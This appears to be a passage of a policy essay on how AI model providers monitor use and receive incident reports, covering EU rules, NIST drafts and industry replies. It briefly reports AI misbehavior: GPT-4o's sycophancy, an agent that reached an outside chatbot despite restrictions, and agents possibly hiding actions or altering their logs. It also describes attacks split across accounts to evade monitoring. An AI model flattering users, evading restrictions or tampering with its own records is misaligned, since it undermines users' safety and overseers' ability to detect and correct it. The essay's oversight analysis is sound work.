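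| Restore an earlier model | An update caused the fault | Useful if the older version keeps the allergy |
| Correct the model | The fault appears in repeated tests | Useful, but may take time |
| Warn other customers | They could have the same problem | Useful at once, through the software firm |
| Tell an authority | The harm is serious | Necessary only if the reaction was grave |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began to complain that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company noticed because so many people posted about the same problem. Users had no formal channel that combined their reports. People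 are also more likely to post about faults that are funny or shocking than about a summary that omits a patient's allergy.

The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it could restore an earlier version of its model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. But restoring an old model also brings back its faults, which may be worse for other customers.

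Warnings have to go back through the same chain as reports. The provider can tell the software firm that the model sometimes leaves allergies out of long letters, and the firm can tell its 400 customers or add a check that looks for the word "allergy" in every letter. The provider has no contact details for the clinics, so if the firm does nothing, they don't find out about the problem.

The provider can easily forget to reply to the clinic. In a useful reply, it would explain whether it reproduced the mistake, what it changed and what staff should do in the meantime. A doctor who hears nothing will probably not report the next mistake.

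### Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice

Under Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice, providers that sign the Code must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They also promise to consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5 and to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

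Providers also promise to make it easier for others to report incidents. They must tell users, downstream providers and other third parties about direct channels to the provider or the authorities, but only "if available". A provider with no channel of its own could argue that it has nothing to announce. That argument would fit badly with the rest of the commitment, which requires "appropriate processes" for keeping track of incidents, but Samwald and colleagues' wording doesn't settle the question.

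Nine items of information have to go into the reports. If the clinic's patient had had a life-threatening reaction, the provider would depend on others for several of them:

| Item | Who would probably have it |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | The clinic |
| 2. The harm, and the victim or affected group | The clinic |
| 3. The chain of events | The clinic and the software firm |
| 4. The model involved | The firm and the provider |
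| 5. What material there is on the model's involvement | The firm, and the provider while it has logs |
| 6. What the provider has done or intends to do | The provider |
| 7. What it recommends that authorities do | The provider |
| 8. Root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs | The firm and the provider together |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | The provider, and the firm for its own product |

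The provider includes the first seven in an initial report, so it needs the clinic's help from the beginning. How soon the report is due depends on the harm:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

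Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution, and the provider keeps its documentation for at least five years. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and address any related systemic risk.

The clock for the initial report starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. For the clinic, the dates could look like this:

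| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The patient has a life-threatening reaction |
| 8 March | The clinic compares the letter with the summary |
| 10 March | The clinic tells the software firm |
| 20 March | The firm tells the provider that it suspects the model |
| 25 March | The provider's tests confirm the mistake |
| 31 March | A 30-day log of the request would expire |

If the reporting period starts on 25 March, the initial report is due by 9 April, 39 days after the reaction. If it starts on 20 March, the report is due by 4 April. The earlier deadline probably applies if the firm's message gave good reasons to suspect the model, because a provider must also report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, and so can't safely wait for proof. If the firm had never passed on the complaint, the period would never have started, however long the clinic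 had known.

The deadline therefore gives a provider little reason to look hard for incidents. The promise to review outside sources partly makes up for this, though news outlets are unlikely to report a single patient's reaction.

On 4 November 2025 the European Commission published a template for reports of serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template follows the information listed in Commitment 9. A provider that learns of several similar incidents within the reporting deadline may include them in its report on the first one. It could do this for a fault that affected 20 clinics, but the report should still give the number of cases, since an authority would judge 20 cases differently from one.

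California's SB 53 sets shorter deadlines for the most serious cases. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include events like loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, but almost certainly not an error in one patient's summary.

### Deployers' duties under Articles 26 and 73

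Commitment 9 puts no duty on the clinic. The AI Act requires deployers to report only for high-risk systems, and the document assistant is probably not one. The version that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, so an employer using it would have to follow Article 26 (in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces).

The employer would have to monitor the software as its instructions describe. If it had reason to think the software posed a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to tell the firm and the authority without undue delay and stop using the software. After a serious incident, such as unlawful discrimination against applicants, the employer would have to inform the firm immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority.

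If the employer can't reach the provider, it must file the Article 73 report itself. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance treats a provider that hasn't answered within 24 hours as unreachable. This protects against providers that ignore their customers, but a small employer may have to write a formal incident report about software it doesn't understand.

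Under Article 73, the firm must normally report to the national authority within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods are close to the Code's, but the clock starts when the firm or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident itself. The firm may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the firm knew it had to report, so an authority could see how long each step took.

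The firm then has to investigate, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. For example, it would need to tell them before switching models overnight to protect applicants.

In both articles, "provider" means the provider of the system, here the software firm. Neither article requires the employer or the firm to tell the model's developer about the incident. If the authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what the office considers relevant. The developer might first hear of the incident from the AI Office. If the same company developed both the model and the high-risk system, it normally reports the incident directly to the AI Office.

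The dates differ between the articles:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 26, for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 73 has had little practical effect so far, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

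Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If the employer discovered an incident six weeks after it happened, it could therefore still find the record.

Even if the software firm sold its assistant as a medical device, Article 73 would mostly not cover the missing allergy. For AI in medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device laws already require reports of physical harm. The clinic would then have to work out which of several channels to use while caring for a sick patient.

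### Learning from nine other industries

Wei and Heim compared how nine American industries collect incident reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They classified the systems by seven features, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory and whether the reporter can stay anonymous. Eight of the nine industries relied on more than independent databases like those that collect news stories about AI.

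Research has found that few reporting systems work well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them. A pilot who expects a fine won't report nearly landing on the wrong runway. The US aviation regulator therefore has the space agency NASA run its voluntary reporting system. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it can keep the identities of people who report secret and offer them some legal protection. Serious failures are punished under separate rules.

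Under the EU's rules for models, a provider sends its incident report to the AI Office, which can also begin the process that leads to a fine. Samwald and colleagues include a statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop a regulator or a patient's lawyer from using the facts in the report. A clinic could be just as cautious as a provider about reporting, since its own doctor didn't check the letter.

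Pesticide reporting is the closest match to the document assistant's case because the people who see the harm are far from the manufacturer. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and several government agencies each hold part of the evidence and report through different channels. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need a similar range of channels. Clinics could report patients' symptoms through one channel, and software firms could report version numbers and test results through another.

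The comparison is useful for finding designs that work in practice, but Wei and Heim picked the systems deliberately and mainly describe common practice. They didn't measure how many more incidents each design uncovered.

Near misses are the largest gap in reporting. If the doctor spots the missing allergy before prescribing penicillin, nobody is harmed, so the case isn't a serious incident under the AI Act. Yet the model's mistake is the same, and the doctor may be more willing to talk about it. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI. Under the Code, a provider reports near misses only as a pattern connected with an incident that caused harm.

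### Adding up individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose a way to find patterns in small reports, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can describe a bad experience, and an administrator combines the reports over time. Certain patterns lead to an agreed response. The administrator can be the company that runs the AI system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a government agency.

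One proposed model for reporting problems with AI is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Investigators compare how often people report a condition after a vaccine with how often it normally occurs. An unusually high number of reports is a reason to investigate, although a single report can't show that the vaccine caused the condition. After COVID-19 vaccination, for example, reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, were more frequent than expected.

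Dai and colleagues also describe a hospital group that collects reports on an AI tool that writes notes of medical appointments. The administrator has staff comments, the tool's original notes and the staff's corrections to them. These records could show, for example, that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The hospitals could then warn their doctors and tell the developer exactly what to test. Corrections are particularly useful because staff make them anyway, without having to decide whether an error counts as an incident.

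The software firm could do the same for its 400 customers. It knows how many letters the assistant has summarised, so it could turn 12 reports into a rate. It also knows which version each customer uses. If 11 of the 12 reports came from customers who had received last month's update, the update would be a likely cause. The firm could then send the provider one report that describes the pattern and includes an invented letter instead of patient data.

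Public systems for reporting problems with AI are still mostly proposals, and Dai and colleagues know of none that covers AI in mainstream use and meets their definition. People with time and confidence are more likely to report problems, so a fault that mainly affects patients who don't speak the local language could go unreported. Competitors or activists could also flood a system with false reports. The deploying firm has a commercial reason not to tell the provider about problems that its own software may have caused.

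Since August 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI services there to give users a way to report problems. The Code's commitment to inform people of reporting channels "if available" is weaker.

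## Whether providers should only act on reports

Many harms are never reported to the provider, and by the time one is, the provider may have deleted the text of the request. Even so, some people in the software industry think providers should only act on reports. A provider would build safeguards into its model before release and fix problems that others report, but leave monitoring to the companies that use the model. The main argument for this is that a provider usually can't see enough of another company's product to monitor it properly.

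### The software industry's argument

In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the government agency NIST, drafted voluntary guidelines for developers whose general-purpose models could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Practice 6.1 of the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), advised developers to monitor their distribution channels for misuse "where possible". A distribution channel is any route by which a model reaches its users, such as a cloud company's API. The draft also advised developers to build or buy automated detection, and to ask third parties that distribute the model to monitor for misuse and regularly share what they find.

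BSA (2024), a trade association also known as the Business Software Alliance, replied that much of this wouldn't work in practice. A developer may see how its model operates on an API but not the context of use. It sees less with each further step away from its own systems, and nothing when the model runs on a customer's own machines. A software company between the developer and the customer may also disguise the data or restrict access to them by contract.

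Deployers have much of the information about a model's use that its developer lacks. The clinic with the document assistant knows that a doctor relied on a summary to choose a drug, while the provider may know only that someone asked for a summary. BSA concluded that developers "generally are not positioned to know about or track" other companies' use of AI. It asked the institute to stop suggesting that developers can effectively monitor a model after another company deploys it, and to recognise that deployers may be better placed to do so.

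BSA didn't ask the government to forbid monitoring. Its members included OpenAI and Microsoft, which develop models, and companies such as DocuSign and Zendesk, which sell software to other businesses. BSA's position suits both groups, because developers would avoid a demanding task and software companies could keep suppliers away from their customers' data. BSA's account of who can see what is still largely accurate.

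BSA also doubted that distributors could monitor use and report back. Many software companies can't look at their business customers' data, because their contracts and their privacy and security policies forbid it. There may also be several companies between the developer and the deployer, leaving those two with no direct way to contact each other.

Any system that relies on reports has a serious problem if the software firm can't look at what its 400 customers do with the assistant, because the firm can then pass on only what they tell it. BSA acknowledged that even deployers could have trouble detecting misuse. The template it published for sharing information between companies is mostly for passing information from developers to deployers. A developer tells software companies about its model's intended use and known limitations, and they pass this on to deployers. For information going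 back to the developer, the template includes only contact details for reporting concerns.

### NIST's second draft and the replies

The U.S. AI Safety Institute rewrote the practice in January 2025, in the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The table compares the two drafts.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main advice | Monitor distribution channels "where possible" | Make and carry out a monitoring plan that allows for differences between deployments |
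| Third-party channels | Ask them to monitor and regularly inform the developer | Ask them to monitor and share information about it |
| Models that people run independently | Consider other ways to find patterns of malicious behavior | No separate advice in this practice |
| Cooperation | Not part of this practice | Track incidents with cloud companies, firms that adapt the model, researchers and police |
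| Testing the detection system | Continually | Periodically |
| Reporting channels (Practice 6.3) | For employees and contractors | For the public as well |

BSA wanted the institute to describe the many situations in which monitoring is impossible. The institute instead dropped the phrase "where possible", though it allowed for differences between deployments and warned that its practices might not suit every context. It also gave reports a larger role, but only as a supplement to the developer's own monitoring.

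Other groups had already taken positions between the two. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, warned against "unrealistic expectations of developers" and wanted guidance for every company in the supply chain. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents after deployment. Developers could keep monitoring under either proposal.

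The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties group, supported monitoring for misuse and agreed that distribution channels may have an important role in it. It objected to developers having indiscriminate access to users' conversations, especially since people may type in very sensitive information. It wanted developers to use methods that show them only anonymous, aggregated data, and gave Clio as an example. In comments on California's draft report on frontier AI, CDT added that companies can share important information about use without compromising privacy. It also welcomed the idea of reporting adverse events.

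The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the expanded guidance for other companies in the supply chain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) proposed a new practice of evaluating how well developers' efforts to identify and reduce misuse work, which is mostly missing from the rest of the debate.

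By 2026 BSA was making a similar argument in Europe about draft rules for how the European Commission examines general-purpose models. BSA (2026) pointed out that providers often don't own or control the servers that run their models, and suggested that the Commission approach the host directly. BSA cited the EU Code's Measure 3.5 as the standard for how much access outside evaluators should get, but did not discuss the monitoring methods in the same measure.

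BSA also objected to a clause that would let the Commission make providers turn off logging during an examination. BSA argued that without logs, a provider couldn't verify that the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose, which is much the same argument providers make for monitoring customers.

### Whether providers can't, needn't or shouldn't monitor

People who think providers should act only on reports may believe that providers can't monitor use, that they don't need to, or that they shouldn't be allowed to. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

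A provider can't monitor a model on a customer's own machines without the customer's help. It can monitor use of its own API, because its computers process every prompt. When software is built on that API, the provider still handles the text but may have agreed not to keep it or look at it. Such an agreement is a good reason not to read the customer's data, but monitoring is still possible, and agreements can change, as they did under Anthropic's 30-day rule.

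A lack of context limits some kinds of monitoring more than others. A provider may be unable to tell whether a request to scan a network comes from a security firm or a thief. It can be much more confident in judging an account that sends 300 variations of a forbidden prompt, whatever business the customer is in.

The claim that providers don't need to monitor depends on how much reports would catch on their own, and BSA gave no figures for this. Medicine has high rates of under-reporting even though reporting is part of the job, which suggests that reports to providers could miss a lot too. Reports also can't replace monitoring when the only company that knows about the misuse is the one responsible for it.

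The best arguments for forbidding monitoring concern what happens to the data. A provider that studies a software company's traffic may learn enough to build a competing product. A court may order the provider to keep text it promised to delete. Staff may find new uses for records the provider collected for safety. Deployers might also check less carefully if they assume the provider is already checking. These are stronger reasons to restrict what a provider keeps and who sees it than to forbid an automatic check that leaves no readable record.

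Taken literally, a rule that providers may act only on reports would force them to switch off the classifiers that block requests for help with weapons. A milder rule could let a provider check each request as it passes through but forbid it to keep requests or compare them. In effect, every customer would have the older form of zero data retention, and attacks that span many requests would be hard to find. In the EU, even the milder rule might make it difficult for a provider to assess the risks of its model's use, as Article 55 of the AI Act requires.

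### Why a deployer may not report

BSA's argument depends on the deployer being honest. A company that uses a model to plan break-ins is itself the deployer and knows the context best, so making deployers responsible for monitoring would leave that company to detect its own crimes.

Honest deployers also have reasons not to report problems. A clinic may not want to expose its doctor's mistake, and a software firm that reports one customer for misuse risks having its whole account suspended.

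Reporting also takes work, and the deployer may already have to report the same event elsewhere. BSA argued against duplicate reporting because it burdens companies, and gave the example of an AI product that leaks a consumer's personal information, which could count as an AI incident or a privacy incident. A company that has already told the privacy regulator may see little reason to tell the model's provider too, even though the provider may be the only one able to fix the model.

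Even a deployer willing to report misuse sees only the part of an attack that passes through its own service. Suppose an attacker divides a project among five companies' accounts, and each company has an independent 20% chance of noticing its part and reporting it. The provider needs at least two reports to see a connection. The chance of getting them is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 26%. The reports might still look unrelated, since each would describe a different and fairly innocent task.

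### Six test cases

The table estimates how well each arrangement would detect six kinds of problem. No published test compares the arrangements directly, so the entries are judgements based on who would have the evidence and a reason to use it.

| Case | Provider checks single requests and keeps no text | Provider keeps logs for 30 days | Customer keeps logs and a program searches them | Provider relies on reports |
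|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Crude attempts only | Likely | Only if the provider also gets the alert | Unlikely |
| Stolen credentials | Crude attempts only | Likely | Likely | Possible, but often late |
| Campaign across several customers | Unlikely | Possible, if the provider compares accounts | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Harm visible only in context | No | No, but logs help to explain it | No, but logs help to explain it | Possible, if someone notices |
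| Fault in the model itself | Some faults | Some faults, and logs help to find the cause | Some faults, if the program looks for them | Likely for obvious faults |
| Model on the customer's machines | No | No | Only if the customer installs the program | The main source |

The clearest argument against relying on reports is that a malicious customer won't report itself. Its victims may report the crime to the police, but someone who receives a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it. BSA itself pointed out that some products combine several models, so that even an investigator may struggle to work out which one was misused. A provider that checks requests to its own model already knows which model produced the answer.

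A customer whose credentials are stolen wants to help, but must first notice the theft, perhaps from an unexpectedly large bill at the end of the month. A program that compares today's use with last week's could flag the change much sooner, and little would be lost if the customer held the logs. Monitoring by the provider and reports from the customer work best together in this case, because the provider can spot the change and the customer can explain it.

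When a campaign spans several customers, only a provider or cloud company that holds the text can compare their records. The customers usually don't know that the others exist.

The missing penicillin allergy supports BSA's argument, because the provider's classifiers are designed to detect misuse and the doctor's request was ordinary. Keeping every customer's prompts would do little to help the provider detect such harms, though the log could help explain a harm that the clinic reported in time.

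When a model's answers get worse, users often notice first, as they did with Claude in August 2025, and the provider has to connect their complaints. But when an AI agent hides what it is doing or works around a restriction, users may see only the finished work.

Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents of misbehavior were much easier to notice because they left a lot of evidence in logs, other telemetry and the models' written reasoning. Rein links to an OpenAI report of an agent that found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

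Such evidence is useful only if the agent can't change it. Rein therefore wants companies to protect the systems that record and display an agent's actions as carefully as other critical security systems. If customers hold the logs, an agent with broad access to a customer's cloud account might be able to alter its own record.

When a customer runs the model on its own machines, the provider depends on reports whatever the rules are. This may work reasonably well if the customer is honest. Otherwise, the provider will probably learn of any misuse from a victim, the police or the press, or not at all.

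Reports from deployers are most useful for harms that depend on context and for models the provider doesn't host, while the provider's own monitoring is most useful for detecting customers who would never report themselves and attacks that no single customer can see.

### Whether monitoring earns its privacy cost

To judge whether monitoring justifies the loss of privacy, we would need to know how many serious cases it caught that nobody would have reported, and how many innocent people's conversations staff read. Suppose a provider's staff read conversations from 1,000 accounts in a year, confirmed serious misuse in 50 of them, and found that 5 of the 50 had also been reported. They would have read conversations from 950 innocent accounts to find 45 extra cases, or about 21 innocent accounts for each extra case. Some people would accept that for attacks on hospitals but not for spam. Providers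 don't publish enough data to make this calculation.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though some of the indicators and companies had changed. The topics companies disclosed least about included how their models are used after release and the effects of that use.

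Several indicators concern monitoring. They cover whether a company discloses:

- how much people use its model, and for what
- how long it keeps data
- incidents of misuse
- how it enforces its usage policy, and how often.

OpenAI got credit for disclosing its policy on keeping and deleting data, but Anthropic did not. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, so serving businesses evidently doesn't require secrecy.

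These indicators reward disclosure, so a company's score, high or low, doesn't show how well its monitoring works. A company could get credit for publishing how many accounts it bans even if many of the bans were mistakes. None of the 36 indicators on the use and effects of models is about how much misuse a company misses.

*2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviews more than 150 documents about the models of 13 organisations. It is more positive about privacy, and finds that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use models without compromising it. This is plausible for broad summaries of use, although the attacks on a copy of Clio show that some summaries can leak private information. Privacy is harder to protect when a provider investigates a suspected attacker, because someone usually has to identify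 the account and look at what it did.

Partnership on AI also found that providers report child sexual abuse material, but that the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are. The leading organisations had made only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest limited progress. Providers shared information about some security incidents but often overlooked broader harms to users and society. After several years of monitoring, outsiders still can't tell whether misuse is rising or falling, or whether monitoring affects it.

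In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

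This finding has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The monitoring that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes in most detail also covers use inside the company, where Anthropic considers a catastrophe from such misalignment more likely than among customers.

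The review therefore isn't direct evidence that Anthropic is bad at catching malicious customers. But it gives customers reason to be cautious about the company's public descriptions of its monitoring, because outside reviewers thought less of that monitoring after seeing more of the evidence. If Anthropic also overestimates how well it monitors customers, those customers are giving up privacy for less protection than they think.

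Anthropic says it caught some attacks only by looking across requests. This is some evidence against acting only on reports, since reports of those attacks would probably have come later or not at all. But these cases don't show how much text the company had to keep for each attack it found. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues wrote that validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment were still at an early stage. The evaluation practice that IST proposed would help, especially if an independent auditor could check the results.

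### Possible compromises

One compromise is to monitor the most capable models more strictly than the rest. Anthropic did this with its 30-day rule, which concentrates the loss of privacy on the models where a missed attack could do the most damage. But most of the attackers in Anthropic's September threat report used weaker models, which the rule doesn't cover.

The provider also needs to decide when the stricter monitoring ends. Anthropic's list of covered models has already grown. A model that counts as exceptionally dangerous today may be ordinary in a year, and if no model ever leaves the list, stricter monitoring will gradually become the norm. A review date for each model would prevent this.

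Another compromise is to monitor only for the gravest harms, such as attacks on infrastructure or work on biological weapons. This avoids much of the argument about what counts as misuse. The program still has to scan just as many requests, because the dangerous ones can't be identified in advance. The provider also can't safely keep only flagged text, since each part of an attack split across several requests may look harmless. The limit works better as a restriction on what the program may search for and when a person may look at the results. A provider could then find a possible weapons project without also searching for, say, employees who use the model to look for another job.

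The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested scanning everything with cheaper automated methods and having people review only what those methods flag. It expected this to improve privacy and save money. Most flags on ordinary traffic are false, so the benefit depends heavily on running a more accurate automated check before anyone reads the text.

The host could also do the monitoring, as AWS does for Claude on Bedrock. The same reasoning supports BSA's advice to the Commission to approach hosts directly. The customer already trusts the host with its data, and the host can compare accounts. But the host may understand the model less well than its developer, and it has a commercial reason not to suspend a large customer. A short alert to the provider, like the one in OpenAI's system, would help with both problems.

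Reports would also become more useful if contracts protected the companies that send them. A provider could promise not to suspend a software firm just for reporting one of its customers, as long as the firm dealt with the problem. It could also require the firm to pass on serious incidents within a few days. For the document assistant, the provider could check requests for the most serious kinds of misuse, while the firm collected reports of missing allergies and other mistakes from its 400 customers. The firm would send a random code for each customer, so the provider could block one of them without cutting off the clinic.

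None of this helps much once people have downloaded a model's weights. A licence could require users to run a safety classifier, but a malicious user would remove it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore suggested that developers consider offering such a model through an API first, to learn its effects before releasing the weights. During that period, the developer can monitor use and still withdraw the model if it finds serious misuse.
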